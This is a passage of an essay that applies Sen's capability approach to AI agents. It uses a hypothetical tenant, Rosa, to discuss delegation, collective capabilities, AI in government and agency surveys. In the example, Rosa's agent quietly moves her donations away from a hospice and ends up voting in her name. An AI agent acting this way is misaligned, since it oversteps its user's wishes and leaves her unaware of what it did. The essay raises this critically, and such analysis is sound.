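Sen agrees that extra choices can do harm, writing in *Inequality Reexamined* that "sometimes more freedom of choice can bemuse and befuddle". But he thinks such cases often involve a conflict between two freedoms, the freedom to make many small choices and the freedom to live quietly without having to make them. He therefore doubts that they show a simple conflict between freedom and a good life. If Rosa hands over the choice of her electricity tariff and spends the hour she saves at the river or the hospice, she has used one freedom to get more of another that matters more to her, so her agency freedom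 has probably increased.

The economist Robert Sugden puts more weight on opportunity. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people's preferences are too unstable for economists to judge policies by how well those preferences are satisfied. He thinks we should judge policies by people's opportunities instead, since everyone benefits from being able to satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have. On this view, Rosa has little to complain about if her agent leaves every option open.

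The usual reply is that people also want a say in the process. They want to reflect on what they prefer and to recognize the choice as their own, and a long list of options guarantees neither. Someone who picks the first of 40 plans five minutes before the deadline may not feel that the choice was hers. In *Rationality and Freedom* (2002), Sen gives the example of someone who wants to speak for himself even though he knows that another person could express his views better. This reason for keeping a decision doesn't weaken as AI improves. Rosa's agent probably writes better comments on the tenants' notices than she would, but that doesn't help if she wants her neighbours to hear from her.

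The reply applies to some decisions more than others. Hardly anyone, for example, wants to deal with the water company herself. People have most reason to keep a say in decisions that express their own views, or that help them find out what they think. Rosa could still hand over a great many other decisions, provided she does it in the right way.

### Conditions for handing over a choice

A person can hand over a decision and keep her agency freedom intact, as long as the arrangement doesn't prevent her from reaching a goal or changing course. Four conditions follow from this.

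**The person is informed.** She has to know what kinds of decisions she is handing over and what the agent will try to achieve. If Rosa doesn't know that her agent may redirect her donations, she can't tell it about the hospice. She doesn't need to understand how the software works, just as a patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to let her doctor choose a drug.

**The handover is limited in scope.** Even someone who is well informed at the start can't anticipate every question that will come up, such as the landlord's offer about the refund. With a limit, the agent knows when to come back and ask. "Pay any bill under $200 that looks like last month's" sets such a limit, but "look after things" doesn't.

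**She can easily reverse it.** This applies to both what the agent does and the arrangement itself. Rosa can switch her agent off in a second, but that won't release her from a two-year contract it has signed, or take back a vote. Reversal is easy only if she can also easily notice that something has gone wrong. If she can't notice, she has nothing like Pettit's virtual control. The more permanent a decision is, the stronger the case for asking her first.

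**The person keeps the skill to decide.** The right to take a decision back is of little use to someone who can no longer make it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the fall. But these doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, and people who hand over a whole task get even less practice.

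Few people could meet all four conditions perfectly, even when delegating to a human accountant, but they should come closer to meeting them when the decision is more important. The conditions also assume that the agent does what the person asked, and that doing the task herself isn't part of her goal. The woman who wants to write a novel, for example, can't achieve that goal by handing over the writing.

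Rosa's arrangements do very differently by this standard.

| | Informed? | Limited? | Cheap to reverse? | Skill survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical appointments** | Yes, since she attends them | Yes, if she approves any treatment | Yes | Yes |
| **Bills and shopping** | Roughly | No | Mostly, apart from long contracts | Probably |
| **Donations** | No | No | Only for future payments | Yes |
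| **Tenants' ballots** | No | No | No, once the agent has voted | Doubtful after a year |

She could correct much of this in an afternoon, starting with a spending limit.

### How small handovers add up

Suppose Rosa had handed things over one at a time. In March, she lets the agent pay her bills. In May, she is busy at work and asks it to summarize the tenants' notices. By July, she reads only the summaries, so the agent has more of the details than she does, and it makes sense to let it draft her comments. By September, she approves every draft without changes, so she lets it send them. In November, the association holds a ballot on an issue she has barely followed, and the agent has already argued a position in her name, so letting it vote seems responsible.

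Each step was reasonable given the ones before it, and Rosa might have met all four conditions each time. But if someone had asked her in March whether she wanted software to take her place in the tenants' association, she would probably have said no. Sunstein's argument protects her choice not to choose, but she gave up her place through five small choices, without anyone asking her about the overall result.

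The loss of skill adds up in a similar way. Suppose Rosa makes 20 decisions a month that involve reading a document, comparing options and dealing with someone who disagrees with her, and she needs to make at least five to stay good at it. She can hand over any one of the 20 without losing any skill, because the other 19 give her enough practice. The same is true of the next 14. The sixteenth takes her down to four, and her skill begins to fade, although that decision may be no more important than the others. Someone who weighs the decisions one at a time will assign no value to practice for each of the first 15.

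Handovers also become harder to reverse as they accumulate. If finding the passwords, deadlines and history for one task takes two hours, Rosa can take back any single task in an evening. Taking back 24 of them would take 48 hours, more than a full working week, and she would probably have to do it when the agent had failed and everything was urgent. Her skills may also have supported one another, since someone who reads her own bills is quicker to spot a false charge in the landlord's accounts.

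To judge a new handover, Rosa has to consider what she has already handed over and what she would have left, as well as how the agent's performance compares with her own on that task. This doesn't mean that she should have refused in March. Every few months, an agent could help by showing her everything she has handed over, with the date she last made each kind of decision herself, and asking which ones she wants back.

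She wouldn't need to take back many decisions. If she spent an evening on the tenants' notices before each ballot, she would get practice in reading documents, weighing costs and arguing with people who want something else. Comparing electricity tariffs would give her much less practice, and the agent is probably better at it.

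## What do groups lose when AI makes public decisions?

Rosa can take back her own vote by spending an evening on the notices before each ballot, but she can't bring back the tenants' association by herself. Suppose most of her neighbours also have AI agents and stopped going to meetings for reasons as good as hers. If she went back, she would find the room nearly empty. Every tenant would still be free to attend, so a list of what each of them can do separately would show no change. But they would have lost the chance to meet each other, and no tenant could restore it alone.

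### What can people do only as a group?

A collective capability is a real opportunity that people have only as members of a group acting together. Peter Evans, an American sociologist, coined the term in *Collective capabilities, culture, and Amartya Sen's Development as Freedom* (2002). He argued that groups help people pursue goals they already have and are also "arenas for formulating" new ones. In a rent strike, for example, forty tenants who withhold their rent together may get new boilers, whereas a tenant who did so alone would get an eviction notice. Rosa, one of the tenants, hadn't thought of striking until the tenants' association called for it.

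The development economist Frances Stewart argued in *Groups and Capabilities* (2005) that groups affect their members' well-being directly, help them get other things, and influence what they value. Stewart's 2004 conference version describes small and landless farmers in Nepal who formed groups of 15 to 20 in the 1970s to borrow from a development bank. Their incomes rose, and they found that officials spoke to them politely and moneylenders had become afraid to exploit them. Stewart concludes that being able to form such a group is a capability in itself, as well as a source of others. But forming a group isn't always enough. When a farmers' federation in Thailand campaigned for land rights, assassins killed 21 of its leading members, and the federation eventually collapsed.

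Solava Ibrahim, who studied self-help projects among poor people in Egypt for *From Individual to Collective Capabilities* (2006), gives a more exact definition. A capability is collective if people gain it by acting together, it benefits both the group and its members, and no member could have achieved it alone. Every flat is warm because Rosa's agent obtained boilers from the housing inspector, but by this definition the tenants didn't gain a collective capability, since they didn't act together to get the boilers.

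### Why Sen resists the idea

Sen agreed with Evans that people rarely gain freedom through individual effort alone, but he rejected the term "collective capabilities". Ibrahim reports in Leßmann and Roche's *Collectivity in the Capability Approach* (2013) that Sen prefers "socially dependent individual capabilities", and would call a capability collective only if it concerned humanity at large, such as a drastic fall in child mortality. Sen later added that people belong to many groups, some of which repress their members. Alkire worries that crediting a capability to a group can hide the members who don't value it or who are worse off because of it. For example, if the association gets the lift repaired by accepting a rent increase, tenants on the ground floor pay more for a lift they never use.

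In LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, Robeyns keeps the term without giving up Sen's concern for individuals. Learning a foreign language takes help from others, such as a teacher or textbook author, but no group has to act. Women who lacked the vote could win it only by acting together. Once they had, each woman had the capability to vote, so Robeyns treats collective capabilities as personal ones that people can secure only through a group. This seems the best way to use the term, because it still lets us ask which members gained or lost. It also helps with AI, since an AI tutor might completely replace the language teacher, but it is much less clear what could replace the women's movement.

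Sen accepted that some freedom belongs to people jointly. In a passage that Alkire quotes, he wrote that many liberties can't be exercised separately, so effective power may depend on "what all, or nearly all, members of the group would have chosen". This suggests that an AI could serve a group's freedom while its members did nothing, if it did what nearly all of them would have chosen and did it because they would have chosen it. An agent can preserve one person's effective freedom in the same way.

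"Nearly all" is a demanding condition, though. Almost everyone in a district wants to be rid of malaria, but most political questions divide people. If 55 tenants want the lift repaired first and 45 want new windows, nothing the association does will match what nearly all of them would have chosen. Nearly all of them may still agree on a way of deciding, such as a ballot. An AI that settled the matter by prediction would preserve their effective freedom only if nearly all of them would choose that method.

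### Could accurate predictions replace participation?

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen argues that political participation has value in itself, gives governments an incentive to meet people's needs, and helps people form their values. Suppose a government used an AI that correctly predicted every citizen's preference on every question, and then did whatever most citizens preferred. The digital twins discussed earlier were far less accurate than this, but inaccuracy isn't the main difficulty.

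The AI couldn't supply the value of taking part. Sen thinks that being prevented from participating in the political life of one's community is a major deprivation, and a person hasn't voted just because an AI accurately forecast her vote. How much this matters depends partly on the person. Many people seldom vote and might be glad to stop. But even someone who never votes has the standing of a person whose vote counts, and she would lose it if officials consulted the forecast instead. Nussbaum includes effective participation in political choices on her list of capabilities, which protects the same standing.

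Predictions could do more to get people's needs met. Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argues that newspapers and opposition parties tell a government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. Both were missing in China between 1958 and 1961, when a famine killed perhaps 30 million people. At its height, according to Sen, the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Accurate predictions could correct a mistake like that, and could also inform officials about people who never vote or write to a newspaper. But they wouldn't give officials a reason to act. In our example, we assumed that the government would do what the AI predicted people wanted. A real government needs a reason to do so, and so far that has mostly been the risk of losing power.

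Helping people form their values is the hardest role for an AI to fill, because people may have no preference until they have talked, just as Rosa had none about giving up last winter's refund for quick repairs. Suppose 30 tenants have to vote on that offer. Ten would accept, eight would refuse, and twelve are as undecided as Rosa. Even an AI that correctly predicts the votes of all eighteen decided tenants can't tell what the association wants, because the other twelve will decide the result.

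A better AI might be able to simulate the discussion and predict what the twelve tenants would come to think if every reasonable discussion ended in the same place. But the result may depend on who speaks first, or on whether the woman with the newborn baby comes to the meeting. If the tenants would accept the offer after six of ten possible discussions and refuse it after the other four, the AI can't discover what they would have decided, because there is no such fact. It could report the odds, but acting on them would be closer to drawing lots than to following the tenants' will.

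Even a perfect simulation would leave the tenants themselves unchanged. Sen, for example, attributes the fall in birth rates in Indian states such as Kerala largely to public discussion of the burdens of large families, especially on young women. An AI might have predicted in 1950 that parents who discussed this would come to want fewer children, but the prediction would not have lowered birth rates, because the parents had to change their own minds. Similarly, if the association turns down the landlord's offer because of a simulated debate, tenants who are still cold in January won't know why it refused, so they may not stick to the decision.

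Argenton and Rossi object in *A Pluralist Critique of Sen's Constructive Argument for Democracy* that Sen's account of which preferences belong in public discussion has a liberal bias, and so accommodates deep disagreement less than he intends. If they are right, real discussion is a less neutral way of forming values than Sen suggests. But a simulated discussion would be even less neutral, because its developer would have to choose which views to include. At a real meeting, someone the organizers forgot can still stand up and speak.

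### An AI minister

Governments already use AI in ways that differ greatly in how much they take from the public. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started work that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents.

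Diella may not decide much. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human remained legally in charge. At the launch, the government didn't explain what human oversight there would be, and reports through the end of 2025 did not show Diella awarding a contract by itself. That December, an Albanian court put the director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest during an investigation into alleged bid-rigging.

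If Diella did choose the winning bids honestly, Albanians would lose little. Citizens don't usually help score tenders, and presumably nearly all of them would choose to have them scored without bribes. They would lose more if nobody had to answer for the results. Diella addressed parliament in a video, so members could not question it. A minister who awards a bad contract can lose her job, and her party can lose the next election. If the government can blame the software, it has less incentive to avoid bad contracts, however well the software scores bids.

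### Automated decisions about welfare

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It relied on simple arithmetic, not AI, but it shows what can happen when software applies a rule to people one at a time. The scheme often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The scheme would spread her income over all 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight that she claimed benefits, when she had earned nothing. The government would then tell her that it had overpaid her.

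It made unlawful claims of this kind against about 433,000 people. Each person received a separate demand, had to find old payslips to disprove it, and could easily assume the mistake was their own. In early 2017 volunteers began collecting people's accounts on a website called #NotMyDebt, and together these accounts showed that the method was at fault. Test cases and a class action followed, and in 2019 the government conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

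An individual right of appeal was not enough here, because people most needed to know that the same thing had happened to others. They got their money back by acting together, as Sen would expect, but it took several years, even in a country with free elections and a free press.

In Amsterdam, people on benefits had a say earlier. The city spent years developing Smart Check, a machine-learning tool that selected welfare applications for investigation, and tried hard to make it fair. It also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the council opposed the tool. In a 2023 pilot, Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation and showed new biases, so the city abandoned it.

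The council's opposition was only one reason the project ended, since the pilot had also failed. But the council raised the question of whether to use such a tool at all, when the city had mostly been asking how to make it fair. An AI could have correctly predicted every resident's answer to the city's question without raising the council's question.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people form a view together. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this, which they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate.

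People in small groups, usually of five, each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predictions in a simulated election and showed the group the winning drafts. Members then rated the drafts and criticized the one they liked best, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised statement.

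More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were selected to resemble the country's population. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, which makes the 56% less impressive. Group members exchanged only written opinions and criticisms, through the machine, so they had little chance to build the trust people need to act together afterwards.

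Still, the system uses predictions sensibly. It predicts people's preferences to choose a draft worth discussing, and people can then reject the draft or change their minds. If the prediction is wrong, they find out within minutes.

Larger projects followed, using different software. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's suggestions, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarize the results. At least 80% of those voting agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. This is useful to local officials, but agreeing with a one-sentence proposal takes much less thought than working out what to give up for it. Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part. In Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch's survey of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one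 run by humans, and expected it to be worse.

### Will institutions listen to people they don't need?

We assumed earlier that the government would act on its predictions. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would keep doing so. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate.

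As AI does more of the work, this dependence on people weakens. A government that taxes AI companies has less need to tax wages. If software runs the ministries and drones patrol the streets, there are fewer officials and soldiers who could refuse an order, and a general strike does less damage. Citizens may keep the vote but have fewer ways to defend it. Changes in one system also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to lobby against rules that protect people. All of this can happen without a power-seeking AI or a politician planning a coup, since each step may look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

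The rent strike works the same way on a small scale. The landlord listens to the tenants because he needs their rent. If he could make more money by emptying the building and filling it with computers, he might welcome a reason to evict them.

Governments already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people, so economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and they have children and grandchildren whom the government does need, so we can infer little from their position about a country where hardly anyone is needed.

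Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists have often found a link between oil wealth and authoritarian government, but this evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods for a 2011 study and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If the comparison holds for AI, countries with strong democratic institutions may be able to keep them after government revenue stops coming from ordinary people's work, which is a reason to keep using those institutions now.

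A more hopeful reply is that citizens will have AI too. If each had a capable and loyal agent, they could read every budget, notice every broken promise and organize within hours. This would help a great deal, but information and good arguments don't replace bargaining power. The agents would also have to stay loyal to citizens when the companies running them wanted something from the government.

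Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real incentive, but nobody knows how strong it is compared with law, habit and conscience.

### Measuring what a group can do together

Garza-Vázquez (2022), in *Collective Agency Freedom as the Engine of a Common Good Dynamic*, objects that measures of agency mostly cover individuals' ability to make choices in their own lives. He uses women's suffrage to illustrate what they leave out. A woman who casts a vote exercises individual agency, and the next woman to vote may want the opposite outcome. The suffragists, by contrast, shared a goal, organized to achieve it, and remained a movement as members came and went.

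He defines collective agency freedom as a group's real opportunity to define goals together and to organize and act together to reach them. He proposes to measure it in three dimensions:

- **Imagining things together:** whether people meet, listen to each other and form shared goals.
- **Organizing around shared goals:** whether they trust each other, divide up the work and settle disputes.
- **Achieving things together:** whether they act, and have the power to get what they set out to get.

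The measure would also cover laws and customs, such as freedom of assembly, that make this easier or harder. Garza-Vázquez only proposes the measure and doesn't choose indicators or say how to combine the dimensions into one score.

Suppose the 60 households in Rosa's tenants' association now have AI agents that negotiate with the landlord's agent. The agents reach a deal overnight. The landlord will repair the lift and insulate the roof, and the rent will go up by 1%.

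Garza-Vázquez asks what people achieve together, and most of these tenants learned about the deal from a notification. As with Rosa's boilers, they have realized agency success but very little instrumental success, this time as a group. Judged only by results, the association would seem more powerful than ever, but the tenants have less power than the deal suggests if they could not have got it without the agents.

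The tenants' ability to organize could improve in some ways. Rent strikes often fail because nobody wants to be the only one who doesn't pay. The agents could solve this by promising that each household will withhold its rent only if at least 40 others do. Volunteers would need weeks of knocking on doors to arrange the same thing, but they would also learn who can be relied on, who is behind with the rent and who needs help with the stairs. If the company that runs most of the agents later barred them from rent disputes, the tenants would have to organize a strike without knowing one another.

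The greatest loss is probably the chance to imagine things together. The agents bargain over what their users already want, or over the agents' estimates of what they want. Tenants who never meet won't hear that the man on the fifth floor hasn't left the building since the lift broke, so most will never want the lift repaired for his sake. And no one is likely to suggest something that isn't on any agent's list, such as buying the building.

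To tell how far this has gone, we could ask the tenants what the association is demanding and why, and find out when one of them last proposed a demand that the others adopted. We could also see whether they can run one meeting and one small campaign with the agents switched off. An association that passed these tests would have kept its collective agency freedom, even if it normally let the agents do the bargaining.

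The agents could also help tenants form goals together. With their users' permission, they could tell Rosa that seven of her neighbours have damp in the same wall and suggest that the eight of them meet. The association could also limit the agents to negotiating over demands that tenants have adopted at a meeting, and require the agents to bring any offer back for discussion. This would take each tenant a few evenings a year.

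## Would existing surveys of agency detect a loss to AI?

Existing surveys of agency could miss a loss to AI agents, even one that affected a whole country. Development economists have been measuring agency for more than twenty years, mostly by asking women in poorer countries about their husbands, families and communities. They didn't design their questions with software in mind, so an AI agent like Rosa's could take over a large part of someone's life without lowering her score.

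### Ibrahim and Alkire's short list

Ibrahim and Alkire (2007), in *Agency and Empowerment*, proposed a short list of indicators that researchers could use in any country. They took their definition of agency from Sen and reused questions from earlier surveys where they could. The list covers four things:

- **Personal control:** how much control people have over the decisions that affect their everyday activities.
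- **Household decisions:** who usually decides about matters such as large purchases and, if it is someone else, whether the respondent could decide if she wanted to.
- **Autonomy in particular areas of life:** why people act as they do, for example in their work or their children's education.
- **Changing things:** what people would most like to change in their own lives, who would contribute most to the change, and whether people like them can change things in their community.

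The third item uses the Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from the work of the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. People rate how far each of several reasons explains what they do. Alkire describes a version with four reasons: somebody or something forces them, they want to avoid guilt or disapproval, they think the activity is important, or it fits their wider vision of their life. The usual weights are −2, −1, +1 and +2. Later surveys often drop the fourth reason and give the third a weight of +3, so that

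RAI = 3 × (own values) − (guilt or disapproval) − 2 × (force).

Suppose a mother rates her reasons for sending her daughters to school out of 4, giving her own values 4, her neighbours' disapproval 2 and force 1. She scores 12 − 2 − 2 = 8, on a scale from −9 to 9. Someone who rates every reason equally scores 0.

The index measures whether people endorse what they do, not whether they do it independently. A wife who follows her husband's advice about money can score 9 if she thinks following it is right.

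### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The best-known index of agency in development is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which the US Agency for International Development and two research institutes launched in 2012. It has ten indicators in five equally weighted domains.

| Domain | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| **Production** | Input into farming decisions (1/10), autonomy in those decisions (1/10) |
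| **Resources** | Owning assets (1/15), buying and selling them (1/15), decisions about credit (1/15) |
| **Income** | Control over how income is used (1/5) |
| **Leadership** | Belonging to a group (1/10), speaking in public (1/10) |
| **Time** | Workload (1/10), satisfaction with leisure (1/10) |

Each indicator has a cut-off. For example, a woman's workload is adequate if she did no more than 10.5 hours of paid and unpaid work the day before. She counts as empowered if the weights of her adequate indicators add up to at least 80%.

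To score a whole population, researchers multiply the share of women who aren't empowered by those women's average adequacy, then add the share who are empowered. If 60% are empowered and the rest are adequate in 55% of the index on average, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82. This score makes up 90% of the final index, and the other 10% compares women with men in the same households.

In 2019 Hazel Malapit and colleagues published a version for judging whether a particular project empowers women. It has 12 equally weighted indicators, and a woman counts as empowered if she is adequate in at least nine. Four indicators concern intrinsic agency, such as her confidence that she can reach her goals. Six concern instrumental agency, such as control over income, and two concern the groups she belongs to.

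### One question about freedom and control

World surveys often measure agency with a single question. In the World Values Survey, people rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out. The Gallup World Poll asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and the *World Happiness Report* uses the answers to help explain why some countries are happier than others.

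The answers to these questions are hard to interpret, though the questions are easy to ask. Alkire discusses a similar one, in which people place themselves on a ten-step ladder from powerless to powerful. We can't tell whether someone is thinking of her boss, her husband or her government when she answers. A woman may have a great deal of power as a mother and none in the labour market, and Alkire reports that gains in one area of life don't reliably carry over to others. She therefore recommends separate questions for each area. Rosa could give a high answer because of her savings or a low one because of the tenants' ballots, and if she averaged the two, her answer would conceal both.

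### How well do these measures work?

The evidence for the Relative Autonomy Index is fairly good. In 2003 Valery Chirkov and colleagues studied 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. In all four countries, people who followed cultural practices for more autonomous reasons tended to have higher well-being. Ana Vaz, Pierre Pratley and Alkire tested the index on a national sample in Chad in 2016. Their results broadly supported its validity and suggested that it provides information that common proxies such as education and wealth do not.

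The questions don't always work well in practice. People found the agriculture index's original questions about motives confusing, so its designers replaced them with short stories about imaginary farmers and asked respondents whether they were like the person described. Kathryn Yount and colleagues examined the project version in 2019 with data from Bangladesh and Burkina Faso. Four questions about attitudes to domestic violence measured the same thing in both countries. The questions about autonomy over income and several sets about decisions did much worse and were generally only weakly related to the agency they were meant to measure. Too few women belonged to groups for the researchers to test the collective questions.

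A similar problem could arise between people with AI agents and people without them, even in one country. After a year with the agent, Rosa may think that "making a decision" includes leaving a default in place. If so, she could give the same survey answer as before, even though what she does has changed completely.

Measures of agency also tend to rise with well-being. Paolo Verme found in 2009 that people's answers to the World Values Survey question predicted their life satisfaction better than their health, income or employment did. This may be because freedom makes people happier, but happier people may also feel more in control of their lives. To the extent that the second explanation is right, an AI that made people happier would raise their reported control even if they made fewer decisions.

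### Alkire's criticism

Alkire argued in 2008 that most measures capture control better than effective freedom. They record who makes a decision, but not whether the result is what the person would have chosen. A survey that only counted Rosa's decisions would show a loss of agency for every bill the agent paid, even those it paid exactly as she wanted.

In 2005, Ruth Alsop and Nina Heinsohn recommended the follow-up question of whether someone could decide if she wished. It helps distinguish people who delegate from people who are overruled, but it is less useful for AI because it doesn't measure whether the agent follows her preferences, only whether she could take back control. Rosa could also sincerely answer yes without knowing what there is to take back.

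Alkire admits that effective freedom is harder to measure than control, because we have to predict how other people will act. She suggests building on the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, in which people get someone with more expertise or influence to act for them. Bandura noticed that people sometimes do this to avoid the work of learning the skills themselves. Researchers using his idea might ask Rosa how confident she is that she can get the agent to do what she wants. That would be an improvement, but it would measure only her confidence, and Alkire also wants objective indicators.

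Small changes in wording can change what a survey question measures. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, distinguish direct freedom, in which people take part in achieving their own goals, from indirect freedom, in which others may do it for them. They classify asking who has the final say over household purchases as a measure of indirect freedom. A mother-in-law who takes no interest in the cooking still has the final say if she could step in. Asking who carries out decisions measures direct freedom. Rosa has the final say over almost everything, since she can switch the agent off, but she carries out very few decisions herself. Two surveys that each asked one of these questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about her arrangement.

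Gram and colleagues object to averaging the two answers. They say that people who value direct freedom often do so because they think indirect freedom makes women dependent, while people who value indirect freedom think direct freedom expects too much self-reliance. Neither group would call a wife who lives on her husband's income "half-empowered". Gram and colleagues instead recommend choosing one main measure and using the others to test how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

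Alkire also complains that surveys concentrate on goals that benefit the respondent, her family or her community. One World Bank study she quotes defines agency as people's ability to further their own interests. This focus made sense when researchers wanted to know how poor people escape poverty, but it leaves out goals such as saving a rainforest or caring for orphans. Rosa's agent could move all her donations to other causes without changing her answers to most of the survey questions.

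### Why income and assets mislead

Many studies measure agency only through proxies such as literacy, land, membership of organizations or how often someone listens to the radio, on the assumption that these make agency possible.

Alkire gives three reasons to be careful about using data such as assets, literacy and income to measure agency. First, the same assets don't give everyone the same agency. She imagines two people with equal land and tools, one who loves farming and one who would rather play the guitar in the city but stays because of his ageing parents. Second, agency can grow without any change in assets, as when a couple agree to share decisions more equally. Third, researchers often use the same data to measure poverty. Studies in Ethiopia, Nepal and Honduras used literacy and income to represent agency, which makes it impossible to tell whether agency reduces poverty.

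A recent proposal for AI policy has the same weakness. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, an unreviewed preprint, proposes a score that governments could use to set limits on automation. It multiplies agency, well-being and economic stability together. Agency is itself a product:

A = η × ρ × I.

Here ρ is the share of the workforce in employment, and I is the average wage as a share of a living wage, capped at 1. The remaining term, η, depends on what happens to the working hours that automation saves:

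η = 1 − (1 − r) × h/55,

where h is the number of hours automated per week, 55 is a worker's weekly time budget, and r is the share of the saved hours that people can use for family, rest or learning. If automation saves 20 hours and people can use 70% of them, η is 0.89. With 95% employment and wages at 85% of a living wage, A is 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

Kandasamy cites Sen and argues that someone who can't live on her wages can't exercise meaningful agency. This is a good reason to measure income alongside agency, but the formula has no term for who decides. Suppose everyone has a job that pays a living wage and can use all the hours that automation saves, while AI systems choose how they spend, donate and vote. Then η, ρ and I all equal 1, and agency is at the highest level the formula allows. (Kandasamy also reports a simulated economy in which agency never falls below 1.1, which the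 published formula rules out.)

We couldn't use a measure like this to find out whether people had lost agency in exchange for higher income, because higher wages alone can raise measured agency.

### Rosa takes two surveys

Suppose an interviewer visits Rosa just before she adopts the agent and again a year later. Her answers below are hypothetical. The first table uses questions based on the short list, and higher numbers mean more agency.

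| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How much control do you have over everyday decisions? (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Who usually decides how to spend your money? | I do | Someone else |
| Could you decide if you wanted to? | Not asked | Yes |
| Relative Autonomy Index for spending (−9 to 9) | 6 | 9 |
| Can people like you change things in your community? (1 to 5) | 2 | 4 |

Only the second answer shows that Rosa has ceded anything, and the third suggests that it doesn't matter. Even the second might not show this. The usual options are the respondent, her partner, both together or someone else, and Rosa might answer "I do" because she thinks of the agent as a tool, like a standing order at the bank.

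Her autonomy score rises because she used to pay some bills out of fear of late charges and no longer worries about them. In the first interview, she rated her own values 4, guilt 2 and force 2. Guilt and force now fall to 1, which gives her the highest possible score. She endorses how her money is spent, but she doesn't know that the agent has moved her donation away from the hospice.

Alkire reports a related difficulty from Kerala, where most women deeply valued their household duties. The researchers couldn't tell how much this reflected the women's own values and how much the women had adapted to having no alternative. Rosa's case has an additional problem, because she is endorsing an arrangement she only partly knows about.

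Her answer to the last question rises because the building has new boilers. She is right that things have changed, but the question doesn't show that she had almost no part in changing them.

The second survey is the project version of the agriculture index. Rosa isn't a farmer, so we replace farm work with running her household and treat her sister as the other household members. The table simplifies some of the cut-offs.

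| Indicator | Adequate if | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over income | Her Relative Autonomy Index is at least 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Self-efficacy | On average, she agrees with eight statements about her ability to succeed | No | Yes |
| Attitudes to domestic violence | She rejects it in all five situations described | Yes | Yes |
| Respect in the household | She and her relative respect each other, and she trusts them and can disagree with them | Yes | Yes |
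| Input into productive decisions | She has input into every activity, or could decide if she wanted to | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership of assets | She owns land, two large assets or three small ones | Yes | Yes |
| Financial services | She has a bank account, or access to credit or a say in it | Yes | Yes |
| Control over income | She has input into how all her income is used | Yes | No |
| Work balance | She works less than 10.5 hours a day, including chores | No | Yes |
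| Visiting important places | She goes to a clinic or public meeting every month, or to two places such as a market every week | Yes | Yes |
| Group membership | She is active in at least one group | Yes | Yes |
| Influential groups | She is active in a group with at least moderate influence locally | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **At least 9 of 12** | **10** | **11** |

Rosa's score goes up, and she counts as empowered both times. Control over income is the only indicator that falls, as it should. Work balance rightly improves because she has fewer chores, but having more free time isn't the same as making more decisions. Her self-efficacy improves because the past year has gone well, though the agent did much of the work.

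Several of her unchanged answers are misleading. Her input into household decisions still counts as adequate only because she could make them if she wanted to. She has stopped going to tenants' meetings, but her monthly trip to the clinic is enough to meet the indicator on visiting places. She tells the interviewer she is active in the tenants' association because comments and votes still go out in her name. If she said she was no longer active, she would lose both group indicators and score nine, which still counts as empowered.

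The designers wanted the index to find women whom other people were holding back, and nobody is holding Rosa back. It would work better for a woman whose husband had installed the agent and controlled its settings, because she would probably answer that she couldn't decide even if she wanted to.

### The UN's survey of 21 countries

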